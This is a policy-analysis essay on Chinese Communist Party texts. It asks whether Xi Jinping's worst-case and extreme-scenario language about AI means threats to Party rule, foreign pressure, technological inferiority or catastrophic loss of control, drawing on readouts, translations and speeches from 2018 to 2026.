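# Regime security or humanity-wide catastrophe: what Xi Jinping's worst-case language about AI refers to

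## Who speaks for the Party on AI risk, and what is a worst case?

Xi Jinping has led the Chinese Communist Party since November 2012, and for most of that time he has told officials to plan for the worst case. He first gave this as general advice about governing, then applied it to economic shocks, broken supply chains and hostility from abroad. In May 2023, a meeting of the Party's top security body repeated the advice in stronger terms and also discussed artificial intelligence. Xi did not specify which AI disasters he had in mind, and analysts outside China disagree about which ones he meant.

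Some think the worst case concerns regime security, an analysts' term for the survival of Communist Party rule and the political system it leads. Others think it is a humanity-wide catastrophe, meaning harm to humanity as a whole, such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI. The answer affects the prospects for diplomacy. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that even narrow technical cooperation between Beijing and Washington requires both sides to recognise a common threat. If the worst case is the Party losing power at home, Washington would not share that threat.

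### Who issues what

The Party stands above China's cabinet, ministries and legislature. In 2017, a Party congress added a statement to the Party's charter that the Party "leads everything", including the government, the military and the schools, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group.

The Party holds such a congress every five years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, which translates many Party texts, considers the report to the congress arguably the most authoritative document in the system. Between congresses, the Central Committee, with some two hundred full members, meets in sessions called plenums and issues long policy decisions. The Politburo, made up of about two dozen Central Committee members, runs affairs from month to month. According to *High Politics in China* (2026), a survey by the Indian think tank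 Takshashila Institution, leaders generally hold ordinary Politburo meetings once a month to discuss policy proposals and check progress.

Xi has more influence than his formal place in these bodies suggests. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022), this is because loyalty to Xi has become synonymous with loyalty to the Party, and national and local governments must carry out policies that fit his agenda. He also chairs the National Security Commission, the Party body that coordinates security policy. The Central Committee decided to create it in 2013, and Xi told its first meeting, in April 2014, that security work needed centralised leadership.

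Ministries rank well below this, and a case from AI policy shows why the speaker's rank matters. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry published ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". Sheehan treats those norms as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily represent the leadership's views. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that contained nearly the same phrase, and Sheehan takes this as the moment the top leadership endorsed the principle.

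Ministers also write articles that elaborate on what Xi has already laid down, such as *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, an April 2024 article by Chen, the minister of state security. Such articles are good evidence of how a ministry understands its orders, but weaker evidence of what Xi meant by them. The government has also published 173 white papers since 1991, and according to the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*, it writes them for foreign as well as Chinese readers. A reassuring sentence about humanity in a white paper may therefore be intended for foreign readers.

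### Readouts, published speeches and public speeches

Much of what outsiders know about Xi's views on AI comes from Politburo study sessions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these sessions in a translator's note to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). They take place roughly every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full Politburo meeting. One or more outside experts lecture the leaders on a single subject, and Xi then gives a speech. CSIS regards the choice of subject as a possible signal of what the leadership considers important. The Politburo has held two sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025.

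The public first learns what Xi said from a readout, a summary that the state news agency Xinhua usually releases within a day and that may leave out much of the speech. The Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, sometimes prints a fuller text later. Both versions exist for a June 2018 Politburo study session on the Party's own political discipline. Xinhua's report, 新华社, *习近平在中共中央政治局第六次集体学习时强调把党的政治建设作为党的根本性建设* (2018), is in the third person, with Xi having "stressed" or "pointed out" each point. Its opening paragraph moves directly from a sentence on why Marxist parties must stay politically pure to one calling the work an "eternal subject". Qiushi published the speech more than a year later, in July 2019, as 习 (2019), *增强推进党的政治建设的自觉性和坚定性*. In that version Xi speaks as "we", and between the same two sentences he raises a concern missing from the summary, reminding his colleagues that the Party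 has over 89 million members and 4.5 million local branches and that a few concentrated campaigns will not settle the matter.

The Party can take much longer to release a speech. Wang's South China Morning Post column, *Xi Jinping’s speech shows China’s Communist Party is still haunted*, discusses one that the Party released six years after Xi gave it. Publication in Qiushi doesn't guarantee a full text, since the journal also republishes Xinhua summaries.

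Xi's speeches to foreign audiences are easier to obtain in full. When he addressed two meetings of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security grouping, both full texts soon circulated. 北京师范大学党委宣传部's *理论学习周报* (2026), a weekly study bulletin from the Party propaganda office of Beijing Normal University, reprinted them on 7 September 2026 with the label "full text". These speeches are complete but worded for foreigners, whereas readouts are meant largely for officials and omit an unknown amount. A topic's absence from a readout is therefore limited evidence that it was not discussed. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the April 2025 session, that discussion of the most extreme AI risks there was plausible but unconfirmed.

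Party drafters reuse fixed phrases for years, so a new adjective or a change in the order of a list probably reflects a choice by someone senior. Lower-level officials take their instructions from these phrases, which gives drafters a reason not to change them casually.

This method has a known weakness, because a new phrase from Xi is at first evidence only about Xi, and becomes evidence about the Party once other people start using it. Xi began to speak of security and development as equally important in 2014, but the Party was still building consensus around the slogan until 2019, according to an analyst cited in *Integrating Development and Security* by the Center for Strategic Translation, an American group that translates and annotates Party documents. For several years the slogan appeared only in security documents or in the security sections of broader ones.

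### Bottom-line and extreme-scenario thinking

The worst-case language uses two phrases. The older is bottom-line thinking (底线思维, *dixian siwei*), Xi's instruction to plan from the worst acceptable outcome and prevent anything worse. An entry in Xi'an International Studies University's bilingual glossary, *百个双语词汇98底线思维* (2021), translates the term as "Preparing for Worst-Case Scenarios". The entry's Chinese text is more exact. It describes calculating the risks, estimating the worst situation that could arise, and accepting it, a last step that the English text omits.

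Extreme-scenario thinking (极限思维, *jixian siwei*), prominent since 2023, is the stronger instruction to prepare for the most severe conditions. The Chinese word for "extreme" is the mathematical term for a limit, and some translators write "limit thinking". In *The Value and Significance of Bottom-Line Thinking Amidst Profound Changes*, an essay on a Chinese Marxist research site, Meng describes it as following a major problem through to its extreme and making decisions from there.

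In a city on a river that floods, an official who practises bottom-line thinking decides what the city must not lose, say its hospitals and drinking water, estimates the worst likely flood, and builds dykes to protect them from it. Extreme-scenario thinking assumes that the dykes have failed, the power is out, the roads are under water and no help is coming. The official then has to work out how the city would get through the month. Meng similarly advises preparing for natural disasters by building to higher standards than seem necessary and keeping spare capacity, because in a modern economy one disaster sets off others.

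Both phrases originated outside discussions of AI. Goodrich (2024), in *China's Evolving Fortress Economy*, a University of California working paper, finds that Xi urged bottom-line thinking in 2014 and more than half a dozen times between 2015 and 2019. Goodrich traces a related expression, "extreme situations" (极端情况, *jiduan qingkuang*), to April 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted trade and Xi called for a domestic supply system that could keep the economy running if China were cut off. Xi wanted at least one substitute source for every important product. Meng applies extreme-scenario thinking to pressure from foreign powers, natural disasters and social conflict at home, and does not mention AI.

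Xi mentioned AI briefly in a speech on bottom-line thinking as early as January 2019, when he addressed provincial and ministerial leaders on preventing major risks. CSIS's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks* provides a summary of the speech in Chinese and English. The summary covers seven fields: politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and the Party itself. Under science and technology, it lists AI with gene editing, drones and service robots as areas where China should hurry to pass laws, but nothing in the passage suggests a catastrophe.

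Readers of the speech have disagreed about which of the seven fields worried Xi most. Goodrich thinks he may have judged the external dangers the greatest, but far more of the summary covers domestic matters, including youth education, jobs, organised crime and corruption. Xin Ming, a theorist writing in the Central Party School's newspaper, set out the bottom lines in Xi's thinking. According to a summary by CCAS, an Indian research centre, they rule out any challenge to the Party's rule, a systemic financial crisis, dependence on others for key technologies, environmental damage beyond set limits, and any sacrifice of core national interests. Xin puts Party rule first, but the other four lines concern other matters. The phrase names a method of planning that officials can apply to almost any danger, so its appearance near the words "artificial intelligence" does not by itself show which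 danger Xi means.

### A security doctrine with the Party at its centre

The doctrine surrounding the phrase is a better guide to priorities. Xi announced the Comprehensive National Security Concept (总体国家安全观) at the National Security Commission's first meeting in 2014. The same Chinese term is also translated as the "holistic approach", the "overall national security outlook" and the "total national security paradigm". The concept extends national security beyond armies and borders to many other parts of national life. Xi's *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), an official English version of the main points of his 2014 and 2017 speeches, lists eleven fields, from political and territorial to resource and nuclear security, but not AI. AI had been added by September 2021, when a People's Daily article quoted in Kewalramani's (2024) *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and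 Security Review Commission* listed eighteen fields, including the deep sea, the polar regions and AI. The Party had therefore classed AI as a national security matter more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

Xi gave some fields more weight than others. In the 2014 speech he told the commission to "make political security our fundamental task". Political security (政治安全, *zhengzhi anquan*) is the Party's term for the security of its leadership, the socialist system and its ideology. But in the same sentence he called the people's security the "ultimate goal", which a reader could take as the higher rank. The Chinese words are *zongzhi* (purpose) for the people's security and *genben* (root or foundation) for political security. Henan University's *A Holistic View of National Security* translates the second idea as "of overarching importance".

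Xi removed most of the doubt in February 2025, at a study session on public order. According to the readout, which CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security* prints beside an English translation, he told officials to put the defence of political security "in first place" (摆在首位) and to protect the security of state power, the system and ideology. A 2022 textbook for officials, written jointly by the National Security Commission's office and the Party's propaganda department, gives political security the same priority. It devotes a full chapter to political security but to no other field, including military security, as the translators note in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Predominant Position of Political Security*.

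In the February 2025 readout, Xi put political security, meaning the Party's survival, first. In the next sentence he mentioned AI as part of the public safety system, in a list with disaster relief, industrial accidents, food and drugs, and cybersecurity. That places AI among things that injure people, which is evidence against assuming that AI security also means political security. The evidence is thin, since it is one list in one summary and an item can belong under two headings. Still, the ranking of political security does not by itself show whether AI belongs under it.

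### One word for safety and security

The list is also hard to translate. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety from accidents and security from threats. In the February 2025 sentence, Xi used it for industry, food and drugs, computer networks and AI. The English translation uses "safety" for the first two ("production safety" and "food and drug safety") and "security" for the last two ("cybersecurity" and "artificial intelligence security"). "AI safety" would have been just as faithful to the Chinese, but an American reader would have understood it quite differently.

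The Party's standard formula for AI, 安全、可靠、可控, has also been translated in two ways. When Xi used it at the 2018 study session, DigiChina, a Stanford translation project, rendered it as "secure, reliable, and controllable". When he used it again in 2025, specialists writing for DigiChina quoted it as "safe, reliable, and controllable", and the editor noted that either "safe" or "secure" was possible. The Chinese was identical both times, but someone comparing only the English texts would think Xi had moved from national security to AI safety. Based on context, Sheehan reads the formula's earlier uses as concerned with national security and sovereign control over AI. He writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

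### The harms in question

The Party's doctrine treats losing power as the gravest danger. Its example is the Soviet Union, whose fall still haunts the Chinese leadership, Wang writes. The 2022 textbook warns officials of a "color revolution", a popular uprising encouraged by hostile foreign powers. A foreign government might try to start one by using AI agents to organise protests in many Chinese cities at once, faster than the police could respond.

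A challenge to ideology can be much smaller, such as a chatbot that gives students an uncensored account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The textbook ties such challenges closely to the loss of power, arguing that once the defensive line in thought breaks, the other lines are hard to hold. China's first AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required *anquan* evaluations. Sheehan explains that the purpose was to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' economic or social rights.

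AI could cause social disorder through job losses as well as through ideas. If it put millions of clerks and drivers out of work within a few years, the government would have to deal with their anger. After the Central Committee called in July 2024 for oversight of AI *anquan*, an official explainer listed employment among the risks, along with privacy and the norms of international relations.

Another possible worst case is foreign pressure and technological inferiority, where the danger is having too little AI. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in the DigiChina forum that the leadership likely sees falling behind in AI as an "existential threat". Chinese policy advisers often quote a Party saying to the effect that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. An official who sees falling behind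 as the worst case will want to build AI faster, while one who fears losing control of the technology has a reason to slow down.

Some Chinese scientists also warn of a humanity-wide catastrophe. In a 2021 paper, the computer scientist Wen Gao and his co-authors described an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence, and concluded that without sufficient countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan points out that Gao had lectured the Politburo at its 2018 session on AI. The paper shows what someone with access to the leadership came to believe, but it was written three years after the lecture and doesn't show what he told the Politburo.

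## What worst case did the May 2023 security meeting mean?

On 30 May 2023, Xi chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission, the first the Party had publicly announced since its October 2022 congress. Three other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Politburo, attended as his deputies. Xinhua released a readout in Chinese and a shorter one in English. Both contain the worst-case language and mention AI, but they connect the two differently, and foreign newspapers connected them in still other ways.

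### The readout, clause by clause

Xinhua's Chinese readout opens with Xi telling officials to recognise a "complex and severe" situation and to protect China's "new development pattern" with a "new security pattern", a slogan that also appears in the headline. The development pattern is an economic policy, which *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress* (Greitens, 2023) describes as an attempt to make China more self-sufficient and less exposed to "external headwinds".

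The worst-case sentence is in the fourth paragraph. That paragraph opens with a general judgement that national security problems have become markedly more complex and difficult, followed by a call for the people who work on them to be confident of victory. They are then told to persist in bottom-line thinking and extreme-scenario thinking (底线思维和极限思维) and to prepare for a major test. Xinhua's English readout, *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), describes the test as "high winds, choppy waters, and even dangerous storms".

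The Chinese sentence recommends two ways of thinking, which would have told officials how to plan but not which events to plan for. The English version translates these as "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios". The word "scenarios" isn't in the original, and it makes the phrase sound as though someone had particular events in mind.

Xi had also used the storm image before, in his report to the October 2022 congress, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. In May 2023 he mentioned extreme-scenario thinking alongside the older phrase for the first time, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's New Measures for Control, Mobilization, and Resilience* (2024). So the drafters strengthened a sentence written before the AI boom.

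Technology comes up soon afterwards, but as a tool. The fourth and fifth paragraphs both call for "technological empowerment" (科技赋能) of security work, a phrase missing from the English version. The fifth also calls on officials to shape a favourable security environment abroad and to monitor a "complex" of interlocking risks in real time. AI appears in the sixth paragraph, in a sentence that lists five tasks.

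| Task in the Chinese readout | Literal translation | Treatment in Xinhua's English |
|---|---|---|
| 维护政治安全 | Safeguard political security | First half of a pair |
| 提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平 | Raise the standard of security governance for networks, data and AI | Second half of the pair |
| 加快建设国家安全风险监测预警体系 | Speed up a monitoring and early-warning system for national security risks | A separate sentence |
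| 推进国家安全法治建设 | Advance the legal framework for national security | Left out |
| 加强国家安全教育 | Strengthen national security education | Only in the title of a document the meeting adopted |

Chinese has a special comma for separating parallel items, and Xinhua put one after each of the first four tasks. In English, Xinhua joined the first two with "and" and moved or dropped the rest. This made political security and AI look like a pair.

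AI's position next to political security therefore means little, because the doctrine puts political security first and whichever task came second would have been next to it. AI also came ahead of the early-warning system, to which the Commission devoted a whole document that day. That is evidence that the leaders cared about AI, but it doesn't show what they feared from it.

The terms grouped with AI are more informative. No comma separates networks, data and AI, so the three form a single task, which resembles the work of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Sheehan identifies the agency as the Party's main internet regulator and the issuer of its early rules on AI content. This somewhat supports the regime-security reading, though the agency also handles hacking and leaked personal data.

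The worst-case sentence covers AI only because it covers everything the Party counts as national security, which was 20 fields by 2024. An official responsible for any of them could read the sentence as an instruction to prepare for the worst in that field.

### The extinction statement of the same day

On the same Tuesday, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Journalists had two stories that day that mentioned both AI and danger.

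Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) combined them. It began by reporting that the Party had "warned of the risks posed by advances in artificial intelligence", and its third sentence noted that this followed the warning from scientists and executives. It then quoted the AI task before the storm, reversing the order in the readout. Anyone reading them in that order would naturally suppose that the storm had something to do with AI. The report also quoted the Beijing Youth Daily on the need to assess AI's potential risks and keep it safe, reliable and controllable, words that are not in the readout.

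RNA News' *China's Xi Jinping calls for greater state control of AI* explicitly presented oversight of AI as "part of work to counter 'dangerous storms'". Neither Xinhua text contains that connection.

The timing makes it unlikely that the American statement influenced the meeting. Afternoon in Beijing is early morning the same day in Washington, so the Commission had probably finished, or nearly finished, before many people had seen the statement. The Commission had also arrived with two documents ready to approve. Xi's advisers could still have known about the general worry, because more than 1,000 researchers and technologists had signed a letter earlier that year asking for a six-month pause in AI development. But the readout does not mention humanity, extinction or machines escaping human control. The opening sentences of the Associated Press report also mentioned Beijing's concern about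 "social and political harms", which is closer to the Chinese text.

Other newspapers found a different danger in the same readout. Two days after the meeting, The Washington Times (2023) reported the "worst-case" warning as a response to growing tensions with the United States. The Wall Street Journal's headline, as listed in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2023), was "Xi Prepares China for 'Extreme' Scenarios, Including Conflict With the West". According to a summary in China Economic Review's *Xi urges China to prepare for ‘extreme’ scenarios*, the Journal reported that Xi repeated the "extreme" language about a week after the meeting. Global Times (2023), a Party newspaper, followed its account of the storm sentence with a comment about protecting the new development pattern.

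### The case for a foreign storm

Xi's other speeches best support the foreign reading. In March 2023 he told business delegates that Western countries, led by the United States, were carrying out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, which Kewalramani describes as a rare direct charge. In the congress report that the storm image came from, Xi also spoke of "external blackmail, containment, blockades, and maximum pressure", as quoted by the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics. Kewalramani concludes that the report's darker tone was mainly a reaction to a worsening environment abroad, although problems at home persisted.

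The new word of May 2023 supports the same reading. The "extreme" in extreme-scenario thinking (极限) is also the first half of "extreme pressure" (极限施压), the Chinese name for American policy towards China since 2019. The overlap could be a coincidence, but Kewalramani finds that Chinese commentators named extreme pressure from abroad as a main reason for the new way of thinking, one of them within about a week of the meeting.

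Kewalramani's reading of these commentaries also suggests that extreme-scenario thinking is better suited to planning for an opponent than for an accident. In bottom-line thinking, a planner asks "what should I do"; extreme-scenario thinking adds "what will the other do". The second question applies to the United States, which reacts to China's moves, but not to an earthquake. Chinese writers describe the method as a way to build a fuller "toolkit" for deterring and defeating an enemy, and to recover from a position that looks hopeless. Kewalramani also argues that planners could use it to think through China's own assertive moves, which he told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission could plausibly include an attack on Taiwan.

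Meng, the Chinese theorist who applies the idea to several kinds of danger, takes the Third Front of the 1960s as his model. China was then under pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union, and built a second industrial base deep in the interior, regardless of the economic cost. Meng credits the programme with making China harder to invade and getting it through the years before it could strike back with nuclear weapons.

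China has made preparations that would fit this reading. It appears to hold one or two years' supply of oil, by estimates that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites, and it is building payment systems that would soften financial sanctions. Goodrich describes the goal as an economy able to withstand "extreme situations", including a long armed conflict. The commission's earlier report, *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs* (2023), tied the "extreme scenarios" of 2023 directly to the pressure that Chinese leaders attribute to Washington and its allies.

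Stockpiles are ambiguous, however. The commission's 2024 chapter says that China's food reserves could be insurance against an American blockade or reflect the memory of the 1959–1961 famine, the worst in history. The commission found no evidence that China was preparing for an imminent war.

A more serious problem with the foreign reading is that it identifies the source of the danger but leaves open what is threatened. Kewalramani writes that Beijing believes Washington ultimately wants to overthrow China's leadership and its socialist system. If so, Beijing fears sanctions and containment partly because they could end Party rule. Greitens likewise sees political security as central to the Commission's work, and notes that in its early years the Commission dealt mainly with domestic matters, taking up foreign policy especially when events abroad might unsettle China at home. Chen Xiangyang,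 who directs a research centre on Xi's security doctrine at a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, summarises the doctrine as "internal as main and external as auxiliary" (内主外辅).

In November 2022, six months before the meeting, protests against the government's pandemic controls spread across Chinese cities, and some crowds chanted for Xi and the Party to step down. An official who heard the sentence about storms in May could easily have thought of those protests before thinking of the US Navy.

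The phrase may also be meant partly to frighten officials into working harder. Chinese commentators complain that decades of peace have left officials with "soft bone disease", and they recommend extreme-scenario thinking as a cure. If Xi wants tougher subordinates, he has a reason to warn of disaster even when he doesn't expect a particular one.

Foreign pressure is still the best-supported explanation for why the leaders were growing more anxious in 2023. The evidence suggests that they mostly feared it would threaten the regime's security. But a blockade could also empty shops and close factories while the Party stayed firmly in power, and Xi would presumably regard that as a disaster too.

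### Falling behind as the worst case

All this connects to AI through computer chips. American restrictions on chips were already in force when the Commission met, and Meng lists "chokehold" technology wars among the forms of extreme pressure. A chokehold here is a product that China needs but cannot make, and that a rival can withhold. Chips for training AI are an obvious case, and building a domestic chip industry almost regardless of expense would be a sort of Third Front.

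On this reading, the worst case is that the United States has powerful AI while China lacks it. The Party's maxim that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security fits this reading, and Sheehan judges that China's leaders worry about falling further behind the United States at least as much as about the risks of AI itself.

Paul Triolo made the fullest version of the argument in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, commenting on the April 2025 study session. Xi had called there for China to master high-end chips and basic software and to build an "independent and controllable" AI system, meaning one free of troublesome foreign dependencies. Triolo read this as a direct response to the "existential threat" that he thought the leadership likely sees in falling behind. He attributed the fear partly to a planned American rule that would have let Washington decide where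 advanced AI could be developed and used. He also cited a growing sense in Beijing that the United States meant to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and to use that advantage against China.

China's record on AI policy gives the argument some backing. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the balance between control and growth has shifted back and forth since 2017 with the leaders' view of China's relative technological strength and the state of its economy. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if fear of falling behind drives policy. But the two aims don't always conflict. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, describes security and development in these debates as both reinforcing and competing with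 each other.

Two other contributors to the DigiChina forum give reasons to doubt the AGI part of Triolo's account. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thinks China believes it can win the competition by spreading AI across the economy, and that this is why the government has avoided concentrating its key resources in a few chosen AGI companies. A leadership that saw second place in the race to AGI as fatal would probably have concentrated them. Helen Toner of Georgetown University points out that the readout of the session mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the invited lecturer came from an older branch of the field. What a readout omits is only limited evidence, but the phrase "existential threat" is Triolo's inference, and he hedged it.

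The May 2023 readout gives a more direct reason to doubt that the danger was technological inferiority. Its AI task is to govern the security of AI, networks and data. That task does not call for building better models, buying more chips or overtaking anyone. If the drafters had wanted to present inferiority as the danger, they could have paired AI with self-reliance, as Chinese leaders do in many other texts. State security minister Chen, for instance, listed technological self-reliance and better defences against sanctions among his priorities in April 2024.

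Falling behind is probably one of Xi's greatest fears about AI, although the language of the May 2023 meeting doesn't express it. That fear matters for diplomacy because Beijing may see an American proposal that both countries slow down as containment, particularly while the chip restrictions remain.

### AI and emergencies in later texts

Later leadership texts grouped AI with different issues. The Central Committee's July 2024 call for oversight of AI *anquan* appeared under public security, in a passage on emergency response that also covered disaster relief, food and drugs, and biological risks. Sheehan infers from this placement that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He rules out chatbot content because the document handles it elsewhere. Xi listed AI with similar issues in February 2025, and in April 2025 he asked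 for emergency-response systems for AI itself.

That links AI to disaster more closely than anything in the May 2023 readout does. Some of the change may come from the type of document, since a security commission and a plenum divide up their subjects differently. The 2024 AI clause also contains only a call for an oversight system, and it doesn't mention the storm or either of the two kinds of thinking.

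Chinese theorists still disagree about whether AI is mainly a danger or mainly a tool. An October 2025 article on the Marxism Research Network's site rejects as too narrow the view that AI is simply a new kind of security threat. It puts more weight on how AI can help the state's own security work and affect the balance of power between countries. This emphasis is close to the "technological empowerment" in the 2023 readout.

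The most vivid official language about an AI emergency does not use this vocabulary. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on extinction risk, includes one about ensuring that mankind can "press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2026 Xi spoke publicly of AI and "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*), without specifying who might lose control of what.

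## What dangers has Xi named in his speeches on AI?

Xi rarely uses his worst-case language in speeches about AI. The table covers seven occasions between October 2018 and November 2026 when he spoke about the technology's dangers, three of them closed Politburo sessions. In these passages he never asks for extreme-scenario thinking, and he uses the words "bottom line" once, in front of foreign delegates.

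| Date and audience | Risk words | Remedies | Left unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018, Politburo | 潜在风险, "potential risks" | Research on legal, ethical and social problems; laws and ethical rules | Any particular risk |
| 25 April 2025, Politburo | 前所未遇风险挑战, "unprecedented risks and challenges" | Laws and ethical criteria; monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Any particular risk |
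| 30 January 2026, Politburo, on "future industries" | Readout: 相关风险, "related risks". Full text: 技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用, loss of control over technology, ethical failures and data abuse | Readout: effective regulation. Full text: also monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Which technology, and who gets hurt |
| 8 July 2026, about 4,300 scientists and officials | “双刃剑”效应, a "double-edged sword" effect | Ethical standards; monitoring and emergency response; better protection of key sites | What harm has appeared |
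| 17 July 2026, World AI Conference | 内生和衍生风险, "inherent and secondary risks"; 滥用恶用, "abuses and malicious use"; 失控, "loss of control" | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response; a global governance framework | Who loses control of what |
| 24 September 2026, Donald Trump in Washington | 滥用恶用, "misuse and abuse" | Dialogue; human control | Who might misuse AI |
| 19 November 2026, Trump in Shenzhen | 人工智能安全风险, AI safety (or security) risks | Communication and coordination; human control | Any particular risk |

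Xi doesn't mention political security, a challenge to Party rule or human extinction in any of these passages, so readers who find either worst case there are inferring it.

Xi's proposed remedy has varied much less than his description of the danger. In April 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, he called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response in nearly the same words. Such a system could help with many kinds of AI disaster, so Xi could order it without deciding which was most likely. But emergency response would be a strange way to deal with a slow harm such as rising unemployment, so he presumably had at least some sudden events in mind.

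### The two Politburo sessions on AI

At the 2018 session, Xi asked officials to assess and prevent AI's "potential risks" and to protect the people's interests and national security. He did not say what threatened either, so his wording could cover dangers as different as hacking, drivers losing their jobs and chatbots giving politically disloyal answers.

By April 2025, Xi no longer described the risks as just potential. In CSET's translation of the readout, AI brings an "unprecedented opportunity for development" and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". The Chinese adjectives differ slightly. The opportunity is 前所未有, meaning it has not existed before, while the risks are 前所未遇, meaning people have not encountered them before. The second word is about novelty, and a new risk can be small. It could describe a telephone scam that imitates a grandchild's voice, which was unprecedented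 a few years ago, as well as a machine that its makers cannot switch off.

Xi was more specific about China's technological weaknesses than about the risks of AI. Just before his call to master chips and basic software, he told officials to "face disparities head-on". The passage on risk comes near the end, after paragraphs on data, computing power, taxes and talent. The difference in detail doesn't necessarily mean that these weaknesses worried him more than anything AI might do, because the detail in a readout depends on its editors. The next session on technology shows how much they can take out.

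### One speech in two versions

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo studied "future industries" (未来产业), the Party's term for technologies it expects to create new sources of growth. Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology gave the lecture, and Xinhua released its readout the next day. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) prints the readout in Chinese and English. Its only mention of danger is Xi's short instruction to officials to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险), so a reader in February would have had no reason to think he had been more specific.

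Qiushi published the speech on 1 June, four months later. In the full text, the sentence begins and ends much as it does in the readout. It begins with balancing development and security and finding effective ways to regulate, and it ends with a slogan about giving industries freedom while managing them well. The middle is different. Xi calls there for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for action in advance against "new types of risk". He gives three examples:

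- 技术失控 (*jishu shikong*), loss of control over technology
- 伦理失范 (*lunli shifan*), ethical failures, or more literally a breakdown of ethical norms
- 数据滥用 (*shuju lanyong*), data abuse

The editors of the readout had replaced all of this with "related risks".

The readout's editors also cut much else from the full speech. In the passages they removed, Xi complains of "chokehold" technologies and asks for extraordinary measures to deal with them soon, warns local governments against chasing fashionable projects and wasting money, and compares leaders who don't follow technology to the blind men feeling an elephant. The editors even cut a request that society tolerate failure, though they kept the request beside it to encourage innovation. They took out specifics throughout, including the risks, so there is little reason to think that someone censored the passage on loss of control in particular.

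The Party also printed the three risks in Qiushi, where officials would read them, so it evidently didn't regard "loss of control" as a secret or as too alarming for its members.

It is less clear that the phrase was about AI. Xi never uses the usual Chinese term for artificial intelligence (人工智能) in this speech. The closest term he uses is "embodied intelligence" (具身智能), meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. He lists it with quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces and sixth-generation mobile networks. The technology that goes out of control could equally be a robot or an engineered microbe. The other risks listed with the phrase are also rather ordinary. Regulators routinely deal with data abuse, for example, and a drafter thinking of the end of humanity would probably not have put the two side by side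 as the same kind of risk.

The comparison weakens arguments based on what a readout leaves out, including Helen Toner's about AGI and superintelligence. The Party's editors could have removed such terms from the April 2025 readout, as they removed "loss of control over technology" nine months later. This doesn't mean that the missing text of the April speech warns of extinction. In the one case where readers can check, the restored passage consists of three short noun phrases, with no indication of how bad any of the three could get.

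### The speech to scientists

Xi gave his next major speech on technology on 8 July 2026 in the Great Hall of the People. The event combined a meeting of China's two national academies and its main association of scientists with the national science awards. Hubei Daily (2026), a provincial newspaper, printed the full text the next morning, so the speech reached the public much faster than the previous one.

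Xi raises AI's dangers in the last of his six points, on ethics and security. He says that AI and other frontier technologies are developing and spreading faster, and that their "double-edged sword" effect is becoming more apparent by the day (“双刃剑”效应日益显现). He applies the phrase to frontier technologies as a group, with AI as the leading example. He also says the effect has already begun to show, which is a stronger claim than saying that it might.

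Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), a note from a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, addresses the second point. It describes a rhetorical escalation in Xi's tone, from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That seems right compared with the "potential risks" of 2018, and people seldom call a technology double-edged when they are pleased with it. But the note slightly overstates Xi's sentence, because a double-edged effect includes benefits, and Xi gives no example of anything that has gone wrong.

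Xi's instructions hint at what he feared. He asked for clear ethical standards in AI, the life sciences and other key fields, to deal with "rule conflicts" and ethical challenges. He also wanted better risk assessment, early warning and emergency response, and better protection for key sites and facilities. The request for site protection suggests a concern about theft, sabotage or accidents. Such protection would do little to stop a chatbot from giving politically unacceptable answers, or to contain a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

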